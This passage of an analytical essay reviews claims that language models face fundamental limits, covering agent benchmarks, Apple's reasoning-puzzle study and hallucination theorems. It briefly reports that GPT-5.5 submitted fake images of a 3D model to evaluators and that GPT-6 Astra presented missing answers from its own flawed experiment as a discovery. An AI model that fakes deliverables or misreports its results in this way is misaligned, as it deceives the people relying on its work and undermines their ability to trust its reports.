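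He and colleagues also erased the chains of larger open models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop is weaker evidence of a limit, because nobody knows how many of those problems a single pass could solve in principle, and the models may have learned to rely on their chains.

### Reasoning models, tools and a concession

Sikka and Sikka considered whether the theorem also applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their intuition was that it does, but they left a rigorous analysis for later. Their first reason was that the basic operation still takes the same amount of computation, which again confuses the computation needed for one token with the computation needed for the whole answer. Their second was that models may write far fewer tokens than a complex task requires, and they cited Apple's tests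 of reasoning models on puzzles as support.

The second reason is better. Writing out the million multiplications in the matrix example would take several million tokens, more than most models can handle in one go. But an agent can instead write a few lines of code and have an ordinary processor do the multiplications in a fraction of a second. Theorem 1 explicitly mentions agents, yet its budget includes only the language model's own operations.

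The paper partly acknowledges this. It says that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and it lists approaches that might reduce the problem, including Vianai's own. Vishal Sikka went further in WIRED's article, agreeing that people can build components around a language model that overcome its limits. His position is sensible, but most products sold as agents already have such components, so accepting it leaves very little of the claim about agents.

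### How agents perform at work

The best evidence about what agents can do comes from giving them work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for pay. The projects include architecture, game development, video and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. *Remote Labor Index* described most such work as far beyond the agents' abilities, but only "currently", and the researchers expected to track progress.

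Scores rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update from the Center for AI Safety, which helps run the index. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. In the July test, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while other models had $50. The agents also had a new set-up in which a second agent acted as a demanding client, comparing the files with the brief and sending the work back if it found faults. The Center for AI Safety thought this helped turn extra spending into better work. That is hard to reconcile with Sikka and Sikka's conclusion that agents checking other agents "will in general not work".

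The same update also reported that when the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones, the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model. AI reviewers could evidently help improve a draft but were not reliable enough for the final evaluation.

A score of 41.3% still means that agents fail on most of the projects. Epoch AI found similar shortcomings when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that a manager would have rejected or returned every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer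 models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which makes them less reliable for checking work.

These failures don't look like the ones Theorem 1 predicts. In one of the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models. In another test, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of Epoch's graphics as examples. Neither task required more computation than the model had, and both mistakes were failures of judgement. Epoch has already removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

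## Apple's reasoning experiments and the claim of a fundamental barrier

Sikka and Sikka supported their claim by citing Apple's tests of reasoning models, which had started a heated argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the models puzzles of increasing size, and every model's accuracy eventually fell to about zero. The team had no theorem, but concluded from these experiments that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some readers dropped the "may", including the creator of an AI writing tool, who wrote in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all".

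### The four puzzles

Researchers often test reasoning with mathematics problems, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Shojaee and colleagues suspected this had happened with the AIME, an American school competition, because models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while people did better on the 2025 questions. The researchers chose puzzles partly to avoid this problem and partly because they could change a puzzle's size without changing its rules.

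| Puzzle | Task | Size | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | n discs | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding or jumping forwards | n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | n pairs | Grows roughly in step with n |
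| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top blocks | n blocks | Grows roughly in step with n |

The team tested five reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, they tested Claude without the thinking mode and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which writes a long chain of thought. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. No model could use tools, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every list of moves, accepting solutions that were longer than necessary but failing any attempt that contained an illegal move.

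### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, both kinds of model failed completely.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, its chains became shorter, even though it usually had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues thought this suggested a fundamental limit on what extra thinking could achieve.

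The errors also came in odd places. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs, but with 12 discs it sometimes went wrong before move 50. It solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. Yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first error around the fourth move.

In another test, the team put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This was surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. For the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm fully determines the moves, the result is reasonable evidence that the models had trouble with execution. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and goes back when it gets stuck, so a model that followed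 it would still have had to search for the solution.

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent problems that are less tidy or need more knowledge. They added that they could not look inside most of the models, and that it may not be possible to check each step so exactly in less structured subjects. These reservations are substantial and hard to square with the team's repeated use of the word "fundamental".

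### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

Each extra disc slightly more than doubles the number of moves. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, so the answer alone would be about 330,000 tokens long, five times what the Claude and DeepSeek models could write. They would have failed at 15 discs, and even at 13, however well they reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers of more than 12 discs when they revised their paper.

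Shojaee and colleagues are right that the token limit did not cause the collapse. The models were already failing at about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, where the answer takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 with eight discs and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, found another possible cause when he reproduced the Hanoi experiment. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then list incorrect moves without working through them. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly refused to try. Chan argued, as quoted by The Decoder, that the shorter chains of thought were "if anything, evidence of good judgment". His finding explains why the chains got shorter, and it fits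 the early errors too, since a list written without any working can go wrong anywhere. It explains less about why Claude already failed almost every time with eight discs.

Small error rates also compound over many moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets m moves in a row right with probability p^m.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of no error if 99% of moves are right | Chance of no error if 99.9% are right |
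|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 0 | About 0 |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would therefore usually solve the puzzle with five discs and almost never with ten, even though its accuracy per move is the same. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token instead of picking at random among likely ones. It still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. However, this setting removes only the randomness. If the most probable token is wrong, the model will choose it every time, and its mistakes will still add up.

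A constant error rate per move cannot fully explain the results, though. Gary Marcus noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight discs. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate would only square the success rate, leaving it at perhaps 50 or 60%. Either the model made more errors per move as its answer got longer, or it changed its approach.

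### River Crossing and the size of the boat

River Crossing had a more basic problem, which is that some of its puzzles may have been unsolvable. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a boat for four can carry any number of pairs across, a boat for three at most five pairs, and a boat for two at most three. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles with six pairs and more, and wrote that they used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs. If they did, they marked models as failing for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

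It is not certain that Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a boat too small for the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. An appendix to the original paper mentioned a boat for three in connection with puzzles of up to five pairs, which suggests that someone on the team knew larger groups needed a bigger boat. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues wrote that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, and they dropped those sizes. They did not say which boat they had originally given the models.

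Apple's researchers also replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. This is correct, so the impossible puzzles do not explain the main result. The researchers attributed the failures to examples of the puzzle probably being scarce on the web. Chan found plenty of solutions for three pairs online, under the puzzle's usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". He also noticed that models did much better when he used those names instead of "actors and agents", and that they sometimes gave the right answer after a chain of thought that had failed to reach it. This suggests that the models were partly remembering a solution. The effect of the names is better evidence for the sceptics than the collapse is, because the puzzle and the length of the answer were the same under both sets of names.

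### A rebuttal that began as a joke

Alex Lawsen wrote a reply to the Apple paper with the AI model Claude Opus. He meant it as satire, and it spread widely within days. Lawsen recalls a researcher telling him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the reply an "error-ridden joke" and concluded that the Apple paper still looked basically correct.

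The worst error concerned the token limit. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. The models would then run out of room at about seven discs, which closely matched the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 discs, which no longer matches the collapse, but Lawsen still concluded that the failures came from limits on the length of the answer. He now suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

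Some of the rebuttal's other points are correct. River Crossing has no solution for six pairs and a boat that holds three, though the rebuttal gave no evidence for its claim that the models had recognised this. The Blocks World prompt did ask for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator accepted either. The prompt in the revised Apple paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

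Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of the solution itself. He reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but acknowledged running too few trials for a firm statistical result. The test does show that the models could supply a correct method for a puzzle whose solution they could not write out. However, the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

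### Marcus's standard for general intelligence

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, accepted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, and called this a weakness in the Apple team's argument. But he replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious procedures reliably. He thought AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and he would not trust a system without both to run the world's infrastructure. He therefore saw the limit as a safety concern as well as a reason to doubt that language models would lead to AGI.

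He also warned that when a model does well on a small version of a problem, users may wrongly conclude that it has learned a general solution. The puzzle results support this warning, since anyone who tested Claude on five discs and assumed it could handle ten would have been badly wrong.

Marcus's standard of reliability is reasonable for a finished product, but a product can include an ordinary computer. A model that writes a correct program and runs it has much of the combination he wants. He conceded that models can do this in the best case, but did not think they did it reliably.

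Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do unaided, but the results apply to unaided models, and most people who worry about AI, or hope to profit from it, are thinking of systems that can run code.

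### Reruns of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. One pair can stay on board and take the other pairs across one at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. This repeated pattern takes 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, there is no such pattern, and very few sequences work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which undermines any claim about a "complexity threshold" in this puzzle.

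On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers found support for the Apple team. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, and it still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four discs and often moved pieces back and forth endlessly. The researchers ran only ten trials at each size, on one model, but their results count against the idea that answer length was the only obstacle.

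A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, through a tower of 20 discs. The solution has 1,048,575 moves, and every one was correct. They did it by making each move a separate task:

1. The prompt gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
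2. The system discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are wrong unusually often.
3. The model answers the same prompt repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The system passes the winning position to the next call, which has no record of the earlier work.

If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts and its errors are independent, a wrong answer gets three votes ahead about once in a billion steps. The chance of any error in a million steps is then about 0.1%. The low error rate for single moves did not rise noticeably as the researchers added discs. This suggests that much of the trouble in the original experiment came from having to do everything in one long answer. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the work themselves, so they did not show that a model can plan or manage such a task alone.

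Checker Jumping was harder. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models a strategy and had them work one step at a time, again without tools. Abbé is affiliated with both Apple and EPFL, the Swiss technical university. Most steps were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers does not help on those steps, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight steps ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle.

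| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One step at a time, with voting | With predictions of later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The model failed every time with 15 checkers of each colour and nearly always succeeded with 16, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold beyond which reasoning collapses. Pushkin and Abbé found that the errors were mostly in copying. The model would choose a legal move, then write down the new position with one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour. Different models also had trouble with different steps, which suggests that the difficulty came more from the models than from the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé thought that numbering the checkers might prevent many of the errors, but had not tried it.

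With the remedy, GPT-5.2 used about 43 million tokens per solution on the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which a short program solves almost instantly.

These reruns did not overturn the finding that language models working without tools are unreliable at long, exact procedures, especially when they have to do the whole procedure in one go. Shojaee and colleagues deserve credit for demonstrating this limit clearly. Researchers continue to study it with the same puzzles, for example in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026).

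### From "fails this test" to "cannot reason"

Concluding from these failures that the models cannot reason means assuming that anyone who can reason can also write out hundreds of moves without a mistake. Chan doubted that he could write the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand, and said he would write a program instead. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the team was criticizing the models because their chains of thought did not show a logical process, not merely because they had limits, which people have too. This argument is better because it considers how the models worked as well as whether they succeeded. But an illogical chain of thought on one kind of puzzle does not show that the model reasons badly about everything.

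Chan also objected to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch a ball with learned rules of thumb, without solving equations, and he thought it was more useful to ask how far a system's rules of thumb carry over to new problems. An experiment can measure this for the problems it includes. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, regarded the Apple tests as a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose failings in language models. Trick questions can reveal real faults, but they are weak evidence of how common those faults are in ordinary use.

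Calling the barrier "fundamental" makes a claim about the future, which a test of a few models from one year cannot establish. Establishing it would take a proof, or failures that persisted while researchers changed the models, the prompts and the form of the answer. There was no such proof, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that, in principle, a transformer can carry out long step-by-step procedures if it writes enough intermediate text. Many of the failures disappeared when researchers did change the set-up. Seventeen months after the Apple paper, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with a later Claude model. The proof checker Lean verified every step, whereas the puzzle tests had allowed the models no tools.

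## Theorems that language models must hallucinate

Apple's researchers called a barrier "fundamental" without a theorem to support this. The claim that language models will always hallucinate does have theorems to support it, and their proofs are sound. But the theorems prove much less than the common reading, that AI will always make things up.

### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely. They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to every possible question, and assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. They call the full set of correct answers the ground truth. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it would get at least one question wrong.

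The proof is a diagonal argument, like Turing's for the halting problem. It uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where each cell holds that model's answer to that question. The proof then constructs a ground truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
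|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Ground truth | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. The full list also has a row for each stage of each model's training. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers given by all of the first n models, so each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

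Unlike ordinary facts, this ground truth depends on the models' answers. Paris is the capital of France whatever a model outputs. The theorem shows that for any model there is some possible set of facts that the model gets wrong, but these need not be the facts of our world. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. Some real questions are of this kind, such as "Will you answer no to this question?", which a model can't get right if it has to answer yes or no. People can't get it right either, and it isn't the kind of error that worries chatbot users.

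Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities. They also call the theorem "inapplicable" to models that draw on outside knowledge, as ChatGPT does when it uses a search engine. They list tasks that would take any fast model too long, such as writing out all 2^n strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. *Hallucination Stations* later used a similar example, but Xu and colleagues' table also shows which of their limits depend on P ≠ NP.

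### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Knowing that a model makes infinitely many errors doesn't tell us how often a user would meet one. Suppose that half of all the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that gets only the questions of more than 20 words wrong is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it makes a mistake on fewer than one in a million of the questions people ask.

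In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) formalized this observation by proving that enough accurate training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the ground truth is. This holds even for a ground truth on which every model makes infinitely many errors, so their theorem and Xu and colleagues' are both true.

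Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and they show that no method can do much better without some assumption about how language works. Nobody could build a useful chatbot this way, and they don't propose doing so. They seem right to conclude only that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm and not the diagonal argument.

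Theorists have since begun to study hallucination rates. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, consider an algorithm that sees strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and must produce new strings from that language. It is told only which collection of languages the unknown one belongs to. An algorithm that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate tends to zero. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that some collections require infinitely many errors but allow an error rate that tends to zero. They also found, for any rate above zero, a collection for which that is the lowest rate an algorithm can achieve.

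In some settings, then, a particular rate of error is unavoidable. But these settings all involve uncountable collections of languages, which contain too many languages to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such collections must include languages that no computer program could describe. For countable collections, an earlier result had already shown that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors. None of these results gives an error rate for English or for any actual chatbot.

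### Birthdays that appear only once

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) comes closest to predicting a hallucination rate for language models. It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. It covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts, and assumes the training data contain no mistakes.

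It also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. In a calibrated language model, the statements to which the model gives a certain probability turn up in real text about that often, on average. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. The argument then runs as follows:

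1. New text will contain some facts that never appeared in the training data. Turing devised a way to estimate their share, which is to count the facts that appeared exactly once. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species, there is about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species.
2. If the share is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
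3. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones greatly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that respond to questions and may answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, w is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is.

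Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 20%. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so w is 364. The two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model will get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also give a method that keeps the error rate to about 20%, which means the bound is close to the best possible.

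The model's errors come from questions about people whose birthdays it has never seen. The number of people whose birthdays it has seen once, 20 million, only gives an estimate of how common such questions will be. The model need not get those 20 million birthdays wrong, because it can memorise them.

If the model instead answers "I don't know" about everyone it has no date for, it makes almost no errors and still answers about 80% of the questions. It is then no longer calibrated, because the text it learned from would have given a date, so δ in the formula rises to about 20% and the bound falls to zero. This is why Kalai and Vempala, despite the "must" in their title, warned readers not to take the result "to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

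### Generating statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, also wanted to explain errors unrelated to rare facts, so they turned the base model into a classifier. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and its test is an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. They proved that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus small terms like those in the birthday bound.

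The birthday example shows where the factor of two comes from. The classifier rejects the 20% of true birthdays that the model has never seen. True statements make up half the test, so these mistakes are 10% of the total, and twice 10% is 20%.

The link is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers fail. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, so no model can work out the answer, as with a stranger's birthday. In other cases the model is badly suited to the task, and a better model can remove the error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read tokens instead of single letters, which makes counting letters hard. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one.

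### Tests that reward guessing

The bound doesn't apply to chatbots that have had further training, since they may no longer be calibrated. Yet they still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

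"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. A model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average and should abstain.

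This is a plausible explanation of why hallucination persists, but the theorem about classifiers doesn't establish it. The explanation depends on the claim that developers choose and train models to do well on these tests.

### What OpenAI said about inevitability

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models". OpenAI's 2025 summary for general readers, which has the same title, responds more bluntly to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

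Two weeks later, Computerworld (2025) published an article headlined *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*. A passage quoted by FlowingData lists three mathematical factors that supposedly make hallucinations inevitable: rare facts, unsuitable models and problems too hard for any computer. All three appear in the paper, but in a section about base models. In the paper, "I don't know" is a valid answer to the hard problems, such as breaking a code.

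The mistake spread to other publications. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) cited Computerworld and reported OpenAI as saying that AI will never stop hallucinating. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites both the paper and Computerworld, and tells readers "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable", though its advice to check facts is still good. But the United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* correctly presented the problem as one of how tests are scored.

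OpenAI's statement is correct but easy to read too much into. The paper's example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucination is not inevitable, but not that a model could answer as wide a range of questions as a chatbot without ever being wrong. Kalai and colleagues also discuss proofs by other theorists that, for many classes of formal languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. OpenAI also wrote that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer.

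### Measured error rates

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the OpenAI paper published in *Nature*, reports an experiment on four leading models from late 2025. The models answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short and often obscure facts, such as the years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. In a second run, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

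| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut errors by a third to about two thirds, so a very simple method could have avoided much of the hallucination. Every model also lost some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Even with it, 13% to 37% of the answers the models still gave were wrong.

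Hallucination rates are easy to misread because testers calculate them in different ways. According to Live in the Future, Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had a record accuracy of 57% on the company's knowledge test but a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. These figures are compatible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of abstaining. It gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all the questions.

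Both sets of figures show that large error rates on obscure facts persisted well into 2026. They are not estimates of how often a current chatbot is wrong in everyday use, because the tests use unusually hard questions and all these models now have successors.

### Medicine and law

Xu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as databases and human control. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is a poor reason for it. If a doctor's judgement can be described as a computation, then by the same argument there is some ground truth the doctor would get wrong too. The measured error rate and the harm each error could do are better reasons.

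Small error rates add up over a long document. If a model invents 1% of its citations, each independently, a legal brief with 50 citations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one fake. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone checks the citations and how the rate compares with a human lawyer's.

The theorems are more useful for showing which errors are avoidable. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting cases that a chatbot had invented. Published works usually appear in many places, so the argument about facts seen only once does not show that a model must make up references. A program can also look up each reference in a database. Errors in summarizing a document given to the model are avoidable too, since anyone can compare the summary with the original.

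Abstention helps only if a model can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. In another part of their experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, so answering was worthwhile only if a model was more than 75% or 90% sure. Without the consistency check, every model scored lower at both levels than it would have by abstaining from every question. A hospital would presumably want a threshold at least that high.

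Some serious errors are omissions rather than hallucinations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) describes a Yale study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient's symptoms had lasted. A note with no false statements can still mislead the next doctor, and a model that abstains more often may leave out even more.

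## News coverage, corrections and public perception of AI risk

Computerworld's mistaken headline about OpenAI's hallucination paper spread partly because other publications relied on Computerworld. Researchers also sometimes broaden a claim when they talk to the press, and people on social media may do so before any journalist has written a story.

### How "intractable" became "impossible"

In September 2024 Radboud University announced the article by van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues in a press release whose title described AGI only as "far from inevitable". In the text, as reproduced on ScienceBlog, van Rooij goes further, calling the creation of AGI with human-level cognition "impossible" and the attempt "a fool's errand". She adds that being possible in principle isn't enough to make AGI doable, which is close to what the article argues. A careful reader could therefore work out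 that she meant "intractable", but most people would remember the word "impossible".

A story on the Dutch IT news site Computable closely follows the release. It opens with technology companies' claim that AI will soon surpass the human brain and reports that a group of scientists consider this nonsense. It quotes Guest as predicting that there will never be enough computing power to build AGI by machine learning, because natural resources would run out long before then, whereas the journal article's most specific prediction was about systems built in the next few decades. The story quotes no outside expert and does not mention that the theorem depends on an unproved assumption.

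The only objections on Computable's page are in the readers' comments. Two readers thought the researchers had overlooked the rapid growth of computing power. Another remembered chess players in 1981 who watched the first clumsy programs and did not expect machines to overtake them. The chess comparison is a fair warning, but pointing to faster computers is a weak objection, because the theorem concerns a task whose computing requirements are supposed to outgrow any improvement in hardware. The proof's actual flaw is that it covers arbitrary data and not human behaviour, which is hard to notice without knowing some complexity theory.

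Guerzhoy pointed out this flaw within months. His reply eventually reached readers of the journal that had published the article, but news outlets that had repeated the release do not seem to have covered it.

### The "knockout blow"

The Apple paper came out in June 2025, just before the company's annual developers' conference, and VentureBeat thought the timing added to its impact. Many people on X took it as a major technology company admitting that language models are glorified autocomplete. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) took the phrase about collapse from the paper, but few readers would guess from "complex problems" that the tests were four puzzles. In the subheading, the Guardian called the paper "pretty devastating", a phrase Marcus had also used.

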